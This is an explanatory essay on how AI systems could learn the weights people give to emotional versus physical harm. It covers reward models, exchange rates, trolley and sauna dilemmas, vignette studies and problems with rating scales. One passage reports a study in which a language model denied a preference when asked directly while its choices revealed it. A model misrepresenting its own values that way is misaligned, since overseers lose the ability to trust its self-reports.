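# How AI systems could learn the weight people give to emotional and physical harm

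## What it means to learn how people weigh harms

In value learning, researchers try to build an AI system that infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings and judgements, instead of giving it a fixed goal. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides this into two tasks, identifying which values bear on a decision and estimating how strongly people prefer one value to another. Estimating how bad people think one harm is relative to another is part of the second task. These estimates are based on judgement data, meaning recorded answers in which people rate, compare or choose between described acts or outcomes.

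Suppose a user asks an AI system about a change in a mole. The system could reply that this may be skin cancer and that the user should see a doctor this week. Most such moles are harmless, so most people who get this reply would spend some days frightened for nothing. The system could instead reply that such changes are common and worth mentioning at the next appointment. That would frighten fewer people, but a few who do have cancer would wait months longer for treatment.

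Suppose, with invented numbers, that among 1,000 such users the blunt wording gives 990 people a week of needless fear, while the soft wording leads 3 people to delay treatment and fall seriously ill. A designer who picks the blunt wording treats one serious illness as at least as bad as 330 weeks of fear, and one who picks the soft wording treats it as no worse than that. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the trade-off, because silence also causes some mixture of fear and delay. The designer may have chosen the blunt wording out of a commitment to honesty, without any view about fear. The system would still trade fear against illness, but the figure of 330 would then describe its effect on people and not what anybody believes.

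### Weights and exchange rates

The figure of 330 is a bound on an exchange rate, which is the amount of one harm that someone judges to be as bad as a given amount of another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same notion for economic games. A player with an environmental rate of two is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one unit of benefit to the environment. A harm weight is how much one unit of a kind of harm counts, on a scale shared with other kinds. The exchange rate is the ratio of two harm weights, so if a serious illness has a weight of 330 and a week of fear has a weight of 1, the illness is as bad as 330 weeks of fear.

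The ratio between the two weights is more trustworthy than either weight alone, because multiplying both by ten would leave the person's ranking of outcomes unchanged. In the economic games, the weights also add up to a fixed total, so raising the weight on the environment lowers the weight on money. The researchers report exchange rates for that reason. But a single ratio assumes that every week of fear counts the same. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which measured how language models trade off quantities of things such as human lives, instead fitted a logarithmic curve to each good. Each doubling of the quantity then adds the same amount of value, and the exchange rate depends on how much of each good is at stake.

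"Worse" can refer to the severity of an outcome, meaning how bad it is for the person who suffers it, or to the wrongness of the act that caused it, meaning how blameworthy or impermissible the act is. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) separates harm from blame because natural events such as earthquakes can injure people without anyone being to blame. People find it hard to separate the two when they rate harms. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a control group all rated intentional acts as more harmful than accidental ones, although the researchers had matched the range of harms.

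The weight behind a person's quick answer can also differ from their reflective weight, which is the weight they would give a harm after learning the relevant facts and making their judgements consistent. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses a similar concept, the "deliberative reward", which is the evaluation a person should apply after processing all the relevant information. It treats people's actual answers as measurements of that evaluation, filtered by limited attention. Philosophers disagree about what sort of reflection would be good enough.

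### Inferring values from behaviour and from comparisons

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formula that scores what a system does, and finds behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes it, works in the other direction and infers a reward function from behaviour. A system might observe how doctors break bad news, when they soften it and how many patients then miss appointments, and search for the harm weights under which that conduct makes sense. But too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) adds that the system must infer both the reward and the "planner", the process that turns a person's aims into actions.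 A doctor who softens the news may give fear a great weight, or may just dread the conversation. The classical method also assumes that the person acts optimally and in isolation. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) replaced this with a game in which human and robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot does not know at first what that reward is, so the human benefits from teaching it.

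Developers of language models more often rely on comparisons. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model, a network that scores an AI system's outputs by predicting human preferences. The training needs a choice model, which is a formula that says how likely a person is to give each answer, given the weights they hold. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

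P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls logistic regression on reward differences. Developers can use this method without assuming that human values really are a single number. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Pooling comparisons from many people yields one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this is not a neutral "human preference".

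People's comparisons between answers set an exchange rate between emotional and physical harm, even though nobody writes down how many weeks of fear equal an illness. Some comparisons pair a frank answer with a gentle one, and others pair a careless answer with a cautious one. The reward model has to give each answer a single score that accounts for all the choices together. Changing an answer so that it would cause one more week of fear lowers its score by some amount, and changing it so that it would cause one more serious illness lowers the score by a different amount. The ratio of the two drops is the exchange rate. It may be erratic, since a score can respond more to an answer's tone than to its consequences.

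*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trained a reward model on people's comparisons of plans for recovering from harm that an AI agent had done on a computer, deliberately using those comparisons to set the weights among the various aims of recovery. Some weights come instead from pretraining, because a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced value biases in reward models to those underlying models. The biases reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling for the source and quantity of the data. Asking a finished system for its weights does not replace measuring them. In *Utility Engineering*'s experiments, a language model could deny preferring one country's population to another's when asked directly, while its choices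 across many pairs showed such a preference.

### What counts as physical and as emotional harm

Physical harm is bodily injury, pain, illness or death. Emotional harm is distress, such as fear, humiliation or grief, or lasting psychological injury, such as depression or trauma. Research on violence tends to distinguish the two by the act rather than its effect. *What you say and what I hear* (Sikström, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) gives slapping, hitting and kicking as examples of physical violence, and humiliation, threats and controlling behaviour as examples of psychological violence.

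A single assault can cause both physical and emotional harm. In *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys*, Kessler, Aguilar-Gaxiola and colleagues (2017) drew on interviews with 68,894 people in 24 countries. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting condition that can follow a frightening event, came after 2.5% of physical assaults, 11.7% of cases of physical abuse by a partner and 19.0% of rapes. In *Predictors of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms after musculoskeletal trauma*, patients with worse injuries had worse post-traumatic stress symptoms. Sikström and colleagues cite evidence that psychological violence leads to physical as well as mental health problems. A survey question about "a broken bone" may therefore imply fear that it doesn't mention, and one about "two years of fear" may imply illness. If two judges make different assumptions about these unstated harms,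 they are weighing different things when they answer the same question.

The word "harm" adds to the difficulty, because people seem to read it as bodily harm unless the question says otherwise. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, participants rated how much harm the victim suffered in various scenarios. The ratings averaged 5.78 for scenarios with physical harm, 2.58 for those with fear alone, and 1.76 for neutral ones. Another study in the same paper had similar averages (5.77, 2.29 and 1.99).

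### Why emotional harm is the harder case

Emotional harm is less visible than physical harm. The adolescents in *Exploring Adolescents' Understanding, Experiences and Beliefs About Pain* described physical pain as visible to others, confined to one part of the body and quick to heal, and psychological pain as hidden and harder to manage. Sikström and colleagues had 71 people write accounts of violence by a partner and rate its seriousness from 0 to 10, then had 340 other people read and rate the accounts. Readers rated physical violence 0.70 points higher than the victims did and psychological violence 1.03 points lower. Their average ratings also correlated less strongly with the victims' for psychological violence (.37) than for physical violence (.67).

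The underrating is the less reliable of these results. It disappeared when new readers saw the same accounts with the genders swapped. In a follow-up on violence against children, *Perceptual discrepancies in the experience and reporting of violence against children*, Dahl, Ngaosuvan and colleagues (2025) found no significant underrating of psychological violence by laypeople, and social workers rated it higher than the parents who had witnessed it. Agreement was again weaker for psychological than for physical violence, though the gap was small (correlations of .31 and .35, compared with .42 and .41). Weak agreement is arguably the worse defect for a system that learns from onlookers, because a designer can correct a constant bias by adding a point to every rating, but no constant adjustment can show which cases were serious.

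Victims also differ more than a description of the event suggests. In the surveys that Kessler and colleagues reviewed, 4.0% of traumas led to PTSD, and the share ranged from a fraction of a percent for natural disasters to nearly a fifth for rape. Symptoms lasted about six years on average, yet 25% to 40% of cases resolved within a year. People who had suffered violence before had a higher risk of PTSD. Fractures vary too, and these figures do not show by how much. But "a broken wrist" describes the injury itself, while a judge who reads "a car crash" or "a threat" has to guess what the event did to the person.

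Much of the harm an act does depends on what the victim takes it to mean. Dahl and colleagues mention the raised voice, which can be a serious threat in one setting and nothing in another. Francis, Tsaligopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective and objective experiences of childhood adversity*, pooled studies that had both people's own reports of childhood maltreatment and more objective evidence, mainly official records. The two agreed only moderately (r = .32). People's own reports still predicted psychiatric problems when the objective evidence was held constant (r = .16), but the objective evidence predicted almost nothing when the reports were held constant (r = .06, not distinguishable from zero). These correlations are small, and in most of the studies the same people reported both the maltreatment and their symptoms, which may explain part of the difference.

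Research on children after accidents and other single traumas points in the same direction, though. *Predictive models of post-traumatic stress disorder* found that fear and panic during the event predicted later disorders better than the severity of the injury or admission to hospital. The review *Applying the Cognitive Model of Post-Traumatic Stress* reports that in 17 of 18 studies of injured children, negative interpretations of the event were associated with more post-traumatic stress. A question that describes only the event leaves out these reactions, so a usable question has to describe the emotional outcome.

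### A broken wrist against n months of distress

In an invented example of the task, a judge compares two outcomes and says which is worse for the person who suffers it. Anna falls on ice and breaks her wrist. She wears a cast for six weeks, recovers completely and has no lasting fear of falling. Ben goes through n months of severe distress, afraid on most days and unable to take pleasure in anything, and then recovers with no bodily illness. Nobody is at fault in either case.

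If n is very small, most judges would presumably pick the wrist, and if n is very large, the distress. The value of n at which a judge can no longer choose is that judge's exchange rate between the two harms. The description deliberately leaves out the overlaps between emotional and physical harm, which makes it less realistic, since many months of severe distress would usually affect the body too.

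Learning the weights then takes seven steps:

1. Decide what to ask: how bad the broken wrist is to suffer, or how wrong it would be to cause it.
2. Collect judgements for many values of n, and for other pairs of harms.
3. Estimate the harm weights from those judgements with a choice model.
4. Separate people's values from judgement errors, which are departures from their own values that they would disown if someone showed them. A judge who gives the same answer for 2 months as for 12 because they misread the number has made one.
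5. Handle disagreement, for instance between a judge whose exchange rate is one month and another whose rate is a year.
6. Test the estimates against people's reflective weights.
7. Use the weights in a system, such as the one that has to word its answer about the mole, alongside whatever written policy on harm its developer has adopted.

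## Deciding what to ask: the severity of a harm or the wrongness of an act

Before asking judges to compare Anna's broken wrist with Ben's months of distress, a designer has to decide whether to ask how severe each harm is or how wrong each act was. A harm weight measures severity, but most existing judgement data records wrongness. A designer who hopes to reuse that data needs to know how well judgements of wrongness can substitute for judgements of severity.

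Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018), in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, gathered 820,525 judgements of 2,941 photographs from 2,716 people. They rated how morally wrong the content was, what feelings it aroused and which moral values it touched on, but not how badly off any victim was. McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018), in *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, compiled a similar set of 69 videos, also rated for wrongness. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* is an exception, because its participants rated 150 short scenarios separately for harm and for moral appropriateness. But its Iranian sample was 25 people, and its scenario categories, such as lying and being unfaithful, don't separate emotional from physical harm.

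People usually think it worse to hurt someone badly than to hurt them slightly, so judgments of wrongness give some indication of severity. But experiments that vary the harm and the act independently show that wrongness is only a rough measure of it.

### Trading one victim for five

In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Nearly all research on the problem uses deaths. *Your Money or Your Life* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2013) replaced the deaths with other harms, including emotional distress.

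In their first study, a man called Peter is visiting a mine when a coal trolley runs out of control towards five miners. In the "bystander" version, he can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will hit one miner. In the "footbridge" version, he can stop it only by pushing a very large miner off a bridge into its path. Depending on the story, the people the trolley hits die, lose their legs, break their legs, or are bruised so badly that they spend weeks in bed. In a fifth variant, it threatens only rucksacks with phones and laptops inside. Each of the 546 participants read just one of the ten stories, and the researchers compared the groups (a between-subjects design). Participants said whether it was morally wrong for Peter to act and whether he should act, then rated the act from 0 (definitely wrong) to 10 (definitely right).

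A trolley can't easily cause emotional distress without also causing injury, so the second study used a sauna instead. Five strangers are sitting naked in a Finnish spa, and a faulty surveillance camera is about to broadcast them on the internet for five seconds. Peter can press a switch to broadcast one person in another sauna instead, or he can push a naked sixth person in front of the camera. In one variant, the exposure causes extreme emotional distress. In the others, it causes each victim to lose a job, lose a contract worth £10,000, or be murdered by religious extremists. Again, each participant read one story.

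The table gives the percentage of participants who said that it was not morally wrong for Peter to act.

| Harm | Lever or switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Mine: death | 85 | 18 |
| Mine: loss of legs | 86 | 23 |
| Mine: broken legs | 89 | 28 |
| Mine: bruising | 83 | 14 |
| Mine: damaged property | 92 | 70 |
| Sauna: death | 64 | 20 |
| Sauna: job loss | 70 | 43 |
| Sauna: financial loss | 78 | 33 |
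| Sauna: emotional distress | 50 | 22 |

When Peter used the lever at the mine, the kind of harm made no detectable difference to whether people accepted what he did. Almost the same share accepted causing a death as accepted causing bruises, though death is far more severe. The method made a large difference even when the harm stayed the same. 89% of participants found it acceptable for Peter to break one man's legs by using a lever, but 28% found it acceptable for him to do so by pushing the man.

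In the sauna scenario, only half the participants said that pressing the switch was not wrong when the harm was emotional distress. This was significantly fewer than for the lost job or the lost contract, though not significantly fewer than for death. Emotional distress was also the only harm for which most participants said that Peter should not press the switch. The design cannot support the conclusion that people give emotional distress an enormous weight, close to that of death.

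Let w be the weight of the harm in a given story. If Peter presses the switch, one person suffers and the total harm is w. If he does nothing, five people suffer the same harm and the total is 5w. A judge who cared only about total harm would therefore approve of pressing the switch in all four stories, whatever positive weight they gave to distress or to death. Any differences in how people judge the stories must come from something other than the weight of the harm.

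A designer who overlooked this could still fit a choice model to the answers and get numbers out. Suppose the model says that the chance of a "not wrong" answer depends on how much harm Peter prevents:

P(not wrong) = σ(5w − w) = σ(4w)

For emotional distress, the probability is 50%, which requires w = 0, so distress would have no weight. For death, 64% gives 4w ≈ 0.58, and for the lost contract, 78% gives 4w ≈ 1.27. Losing £10,000 would then be more than twice as bad as being murdered. The same calculation on the lever stories from the mine makes death about 9% worse than bruising. The arithmetic is correct, but the participants never compared these harms with each other.

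It is less clear what did change people's answers. Gold and colleagues suggest that people may see emotional distress as a kind of bodily harm, or that they weigh the harm Peter prevents against the single victim's right not to be harmed. The stories also differ in other ways. In the lost-contract variant the victims do not mind nudity, but in the distress variant the broadcast violates their principles, so Peter arguably wrongs the single victim twice. Acceptance of a death also fell from 85% in the mine story to 64% in the sauna story, a larger drop than the one from death to distress within the sauna story. The comparison between studies is loose, but it suggests that the plot can affect answers as much as the type of harm does.

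To find an exchange rate between two kinds of harm, a researcher needs a dilemma with a different kind on each side. Gold and colleagues describe an experiment by John Mikhail in which a train was heading for five million dollars of railway equipment, and diverting it would kill a man on the side track. No participant thought it permissible to divert the train. This dilemma does compare a life with property, but participants were still judging what a bystander may do rather than how severe each harm is.

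The paper's report of the sauna study also contains some errors. It gives the number of participants as 386, but its counts of men, women and people who did not state their gender add up to 428, as do the groups in its statistical tests. The average ratings for pushing in the sauna (3.00, 2.75, 3.75 and 2.75) are identical, down to the standard deviations, to the first four averages for pushing in the mine, probably because of a copying error. They also conflict with the text, which gives an average of 5.15 for job loss across both versions. If the averages were 5.64 for the switch and 2.75 for the push, about five in six participants must have read the switch version to produce that overall average. The percentages in the table above do not show this problem.

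### Emotional and physical harm in standard vignettes

The Moral Foundations Vignettes are a widely used set of 132 one-sentence scenarios that each begin with "You see". Most describe a violation of one moral norm, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others. Of the care scenarios, 16 describe emotional harm to a person, 7 describe physical harm to a person and 9 describe physical harm to an animal. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used some of these scenarios and gives the examples of a woman commenting out loud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans, and a zoo trainer jabbing a dolphin to make it perform.

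About 30 people rated each scenario in the set from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong) and said which norm it violated. A scenario stayed in the set only if at least 60% of them named the norm it was meant to violate. Average ratings ranged from 2.0 for disloyalty to 2.8 for degrading or disgusting acts, with care violations in between. Behaviour that was merely odd, such as drinking coffee with a spoon, averaged 0.2.

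A larger group then rated every scenario, and the developers used factor analysis, which finds sets of items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together from person to person. All 16 scenarios of emotional harm formed one set. The only physical harm linked to that set was a slap during an argument, which participants may have read as humiliating as well as painful. Another set contained the harms to animals and three of the seven physical harms to people. Someone who is unusually harsh about insults is therefore not necessarily harsh about injuries, which is a reason to estimate separate weights for emotional and physical harm.

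The vignettes do not supply those weights. Most of the physical harms happen to animals, so if people rated emotional and physical harm as differently wrong on average, the difference would partly reflect how they feel about animals. The developers also chose scenarios for how clearly each violated one norm, so they did not need to match insults and injuries by how much the victim suffers.

### The same harm from a relative and from a stranger

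McKee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, adapted twelve of the care vignettes, all with human victims, for 6,354 people in Brazil, China, Korea, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six described emotional harm, such as a woman mocking a man whose girlfriend has left him, and six described physical harm, such as a woman pouring hot coffee on a man who has insulted her. The researchers varied whether the agent and the victim were insiders (for instance members of the participant's family) or outsiders (strangers). Each participant rated how morally wrong the act was, from 1 to 100, in four vignettes that were either all emotional or all physical. They also said how close they felt to the agent and to the victim.

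The table shows the estimates from the two statistical models. The first row is the predicted rating when one insider harms another and the participant is Brazilian and feels equally close to both people. The other rows show changes from that rating.

| | Emotional harm | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (insider harms insider, Brazil) | 83.82 | 91.58 |
| Insider harms outsider | +3.45 | +0.08 |
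| Outsider harms insider | +2.93 | +3.90 |
| Outsider harms outsider | −1.88 | −2.25 |
| Each step closer to the agent than to the victim | −3.72 | −1.87 |
| Romania | −3.20 | −2.11 |
| Korea | −4.87 | −3.53 |
| United Kingdom | −10.20 | −3.97 |
| United States | −15.49 | −7.51 |
| China | −15.41 | −15.92 |

The +0.08 is indistinguishable from zero, and the row on closeness applies to cases where both people are insiders.

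Participants in every country rated the physical harms as more wrong than the emotional ones. The gap ranges from about 7 points in China to nearly 16 in the United States, where the predicted ratings are 68 for emotional harm and 84 for physical harm. These ratings don't show that Americans give emotional harm four-fifths of the weight of physical harm, because the vignettes do not match the insults and the injuries for severity, the scale stops at 100, and no participant judged both kinds. The samples also differed. The Brazilians were mostly students and 78% of them were women, so some of the differences between countries may come from who was sampled. A designer can decide what to do about real differences between countries at the stage where they handle disagreement.

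Two rows of the table offer a cleaner test of whether wrongness follows severity. The victim is an outsider in both, but the person who causes the harm is an insider in one and an outsider in the other. Nothing in the vignette makes the remark or the injury hurt more in either case. Yet participants who felt equally close to both people rated emotional harm 5.33 points more wrong when an insider caused it, and physical harm 2.33 points more wrong. McKee and colleagues conclude that people generally judge outsiders more harshly than insiders, but their estimates support this only when the victim is an insider.

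Closeness to the agent also softened judgements of emotional harm about twice as much as judgements of physical harm. The researchers suspect this is because physical injuries are easier to see, and so harder to explain away. If they are right, ratings of wrongness distort the weight of emotional harm more than the weight of physical harm. But the effects are modest. Country, closeness and the identities of the two people together explain 9% of the variation in ratings of emotional harm and 13% of the variation in ratings of physical harm.

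### Aversion to the act itself

Someone judging a story about strangers may still react to the act as well as to its result. In *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman tried to separate these reactions. They measured aversion to acts by asking participants how much it would upset them to do violent-looking but harmless things, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife with a retractable blade. They measured aversion to suffering by asking how much it would upset participants to witness other people's pain, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. Participants also judged dilemmas in which an agent harms or kills one person to save several.

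In the first experiment, with 330 participants, the two aversions predicted condemnation about equally well (correlations of .35 and .34). But people had answered the questions about aversion just before reading the dilemmas, which may have suggested a connection to them. The researchers therefore went back to 93 people who had judged dilemmas two to three years earlier. Aversion to acts still correlated with those old judgements (.31). The correlation for aversion to suffering was weaker (.18), and it vanished when the researchers held aversion to acts constant. A third experiment gave the two sets of questions to separate groups of 73 people and hid them among filler questions. The correlations were .49 for aversion to acts and .15 for aversion to suffering.

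These results would seem to show that suffering hardly matters to judgements of wrongness. In such dilemmas, though, somebody suffers whatever the agent does, so an aversion to suffering can pull a judge in either direction. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem in their fifth experiment. A terminally ill man asks someone to kill him, and participants considered 23 ways of doing it, including pills, a pillow and a shot to the head. One group rated how wrong each method would be. Another rated how much the man would suffer, and a third rated how much it would upset them to act out the method in a film, with no possibility of harm. With each average measured in standard deviations, the best fit was:

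wrongness = 0.58 × aversion to acting it out + 0.60 × suffering

Together the two explained 79% of the variation in wrongness among the methods, and they were almost unrelated (r = .13). So suffering does matter when only one person can suffer, but the look and feel of the act matters about as much.

Under the equation, two methods that cause equal suffering would differ in wrongness by 0.58 standard deviations if one were a standard deviation more upsetting to act out. A designer who attributed the whole difference to suffering would wrongly infer that the more upsetting method causes almost a full standard deviation more of it.

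Miller and colleagues believe that people acquire these aversions because certain acts so often lead to visible distress, and that the strongest aversions are therefore to pushing, stabbing and other uses of direct force. Their experiments did not compare physical with emotional harm. But if the explanation is correct, ratings of wrongness probably overstate physical harm relative to emotional harm, because injuring someone often takes force, while an email can cause months of distress without any. The explanation also accounts for the tendency to judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts, since doing nothing has no features that could trigger an aversion. In the example of the changing mole, a system that treated ratings of wrongness as ratings of severity might therefore underestimate the harm of a missing warning, although the untreated cancer would be just as bad for the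 patient.

### Whose act the question describes

A question about whether an act is wrong has to specify who acts. When the aim is to guide an AI system, that could be a person in the system's position, the system itself, or the people who designed it. Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether the choice makes a difference in *The Alignment Target Problem*. They told 1,002 US adults about a runaway train carrying four miners. The four will die unless someone diverts the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner.

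Each participant read one of four versions. A repairman stands at the switch in the first version and an advanced repair robot in the second. The third adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot. In the fourth, participants judged the engineers rather than the robot, saying whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train and whether they should.

| Who participants judged | Permissible to divert (%) | Should divert (%) |
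|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| Robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9 | 65.3 |

The repairman and the robot got the same verdict on permissibility, and the difference in what they should do could easily be chance. Approval was 8 to 13 percentage points lower in the versions with engineers than for the robot alone. The evidence for a drop relative to the repairman is weaker. Only the drop in permissibility for the programmed robot was statistically significant (p = .027), while the drops for the engineers narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = .050 for permissibility and .058 for what they should do). Chen and Xie call the shift substantial, which is too strong a word for differences of this size. The last two rows are also close together, so mentioning engineers may matter more than whether the question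 asks about them or the robot.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Participants may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or they may object to leaving such a decision to a machine. Some participants' comments fit the second explanation. Among those who judged the programmed robot, 12.4% mentioned that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without hearing about engineers. The story does not specify whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people might judge a system that learned its values differently.

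For Chen and Xie, the results raise the question of which set of norms developers should aim at. An AI system can learn harm weights before that question is answered. The same miners live or die in all four versions, and a miner's death is no less severe because an engineer planned for it. If the question about severity mentions no agent, nobody has to decide whose act it describes.

An AI system that only minimised total weighted harm would push the large miner off the footbridge, which 82% of participants in the mine study called wrong. Designers therefore have good reason to collect judgements of wrongness as well, and to use them to limit what the system may do. That isn't a good reason to derive harm weights from these judgements, though. If a single number mixes severity and wrongness, a designer can't tell whether people condemned an act because it hurt someone badly or because it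 looked violent. The number would then be misleading in a new situation where the same harm comes about in a different way, for instance through a badly worded medical answer.

### A question that isolates severity

To measure severity alone, a question can describe what a person goes through and leave out anyone who might have caused it. Here is an invented template:

> [Name] has [condition] for [duration]. During this time, [how strong it is, how often it occurs and what the person cannot do]. Afterwards, [how far the person recovers]. Nobody caused this and nobody is to blame. How bad is this for [name]?

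The invented wrist example already includes most of these details. It still needs a description of how bad Anna's injury is while it lasts, for instance that the pain is strong for the first few days and then mild, and that she cannot use the hand. A judge can rate each case or compare the two, and comparing them is more useful for estimating an exchange rate.

The question leaves out the agent so that answers don't depend on whether the case involves a lever or a push, a relative or a stranger, or a robot or its engineers. It gives a duration because judges will otherwise supply their own. The sauna story mentions "extreme emotional distress" without saying how long it lasts, so one participant may have imagined an afternoon of distress and another a decade, but the story about bruising specifies weeks in bed. "Extreme" is also vague about intensity, and describing what Ben feels and how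 often he feels it leaves less room for interpretation. Without a statement about recovery, some judges would assume that Anna's wrist aches for years or that Ben's fear returns. The question asks "how bad" rather than "how much harm" because people tend to read "harm" as bodily harm.

This method is harder to apply to some emotional harms. Ben's distress has no stated cause, so a judge may imagine an abusive partner even when told that nobody is to blame. The designer can prevent this by naming an innocent cause, such as a storm that damaged nothing and injured nobody. Humiliation is more difficult because it usually involves other people. The best option may be to describe what the victim feels and for how long, and to say in every version that the other person acted by accident. But this leaves out the victim's knowledge that someone humiliated them on purpose, which is part of what makes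 deliberate humiliation painful. If that knowledge makes the victim feel worse, the extra distress is part of the severity of the outcome, and the question has to describe it as something the victim feels.

A designer can test the wording by giving a second, randomly chosen group a version in which someone deliberately pushes Anna on the ice. The injury, the pain and the recovery stay the same, so the severity ratings should too. If they rise, either blame is still affecting the answers or the judges do not believe that Anna could recover from a deliberate push without lasting fear. Asking the judges how afraid they think she will be afterwards would help tell these explanations apart.

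## Collecting judgements that compare different kinds of harm

A judge comparing Anna's wrist injury with Ben's distress can rate each one separately, say which is worse, or adjust the months of distress until the two seem equally bad. Researchers can also offer people a choice with real consequences and record what they choose. The same person's responses may imply different exchange rates between the two kinds of harm in different formats, so a designer has to know what each format measures.

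### Rating one case at a time

Ratings are easy to collect because a judge never has to weigh a fracture against fear, but that also makes them hard to use. Suppose a judge gives both a broken wrist and four months of distress 6 out of 10. The judge may think the two are equally bad, or may mean that the wrist is fairly bad for an injury and the distress is fairly bad for a period of distress.

Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) argue in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that people usually judge a case against others of its own kind. Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. They would also readily call the burns of a child whose pyjamas caught fire very severe, but they would be comparing the burns with other injuries, not with ruined reputations or dying dolphins. The researchers call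 this "normalization" and think it affects emotions as well as words. For example, a dinner guest who insults the hostess may provoke more anger than an official whose misconduct did far more damage.

They tested the idea on 1,035 people in Texas who were eligible for jury service. Participants read summaries, each about 200 words long, of cases in which a large company had harmed someone. Assuming that the victim had already received $500,000 in compensation, they decided on punitive damages, an additional sum meant to punish the company. Each of three pairs of cases matched a physical injury with a financial loss. In one pair, the first case involved a child who needed hospital care after a childproof safety cap failed, and the second involved a company that sold repainted cars as new.

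Participants first judged one case alone. A third of them used a scale from 0 to 8, and the rest named a sum in dollars. Participants then saw the other case in the pair, said whether it deserved more punishment, less or the same, and judged it in the same way. Some participants saw the injury first and others second, so the researchers could compare isolated judgements with comparative ones.

The median award for an injury rose in all three cases when people judged the injury beside a financial loss instead of alone, from an average of $1 million to $2.25 million. The awards for financial loss did not change significantly, and the ratings followed a similar pattern. People were also willing to pay more for a public cause that protected human health when they had just considered an environmental one. Sunstein and colleagues call any such shift a "judgment reversal", even if the ranking of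 the two cases stays the same.

The shift in dollar awards suggests that the comparison changed how much punishment people wanted, because a dollar is worth the same in every case. A shift in ratings alone could have come from how people use words, as when they call an eagle large, meaning large for a bird.

Some evidence from real courts shows the same pattern. In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues discuss an analysis by Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells, who compared awards by juries, which see one case, with awards by judges, who see many kinds. Juries set punitive damages at about the same ratio to compensation whether or not anyone had suffered a bodily injury, while judges set a much higher ratio when someone had. This is what we would expect from normalization if judges compare cases across categories, but Sunstein and colleagues know of no direct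 evidence that they do.

None of these experiments compared physical with emotional harm, and punitive damages reflect how outrageous an act was as well as how much it hurt. But the problem they reveal is serious for any dataset of ratings that covers both kinds of harm. Suppose, as a simplified and invented model, that a judge's ratings follow this rule:

rating = 10 × severity ÷ (severity of the worst case of that kind the judge has in mind)

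A judge might rate each kind of harm out of 10, where 10 is the worst harm of that kind they can think of. If their worst emotional harm has a severity of 40 and their worst physical harm has a severity of 100, a rating of 6 means a severity of 24 for an emotional harm and 60 for a physical one. A system that compared these ratings directly would treat the two harms as equally bad, although the judge considers the physical harm two and a half times as bad. Adding judges would not help if they all scale their ratings this way.

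Such ratings can still rank insults against other insults and injuries against other injuries. Sunstein and colleagues report that people agree well on rankings within a category, at least for personal injuries. The ratings are unreliable for comparisons between categories. For example, no participant in the study by McKee and colleagues rated both kinds, so a direct comparison might have shown a larger or smaller gap between them. Mixing both kinds in one questionnaire may help, since a judge who has just read about a fracture may remember it when rating an insult, but a rating question doesn't require judges to compare the two.

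### Turning judgements into dollars or years

Money might seem to offer a common scale for all harms. Sunstein and colleagues identify a further obstacle, which they call the translation problem: people have no shared rule for turning a moral judgement into dollars of damages or years in prison. They found that a simple formula predicted punitive awards well across 28 scenarios:

punitive award = outrageousness × severity × translation factor

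People broadly agree on how outrageous an act was and how severe an injury is. They disagree on how to translate those judgements into dollars, and their answers depend on things like how much the plaintiff asked for. Mock juries deliberating on the same case sometimes gave awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more. Sunstein (2024) says in *The outrage heuristic* that groups which agree on a rating of 4 out of 6 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

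Some people give higher dollar amounts than others, which can reverse the exchange rate between two harms if different people price each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge prices the broken wrist at $50,000 and another prices Ben's distress at $20,000. The wrist appears to be two and a half times as bad as the distress. But the first judge would have priced the distress at $200,000, and the second would have priced the wrist at $5,000. Both think the distress is four times as bad as the wrist, and they differ only in that the first judge's dollar amounts are ten times as high.

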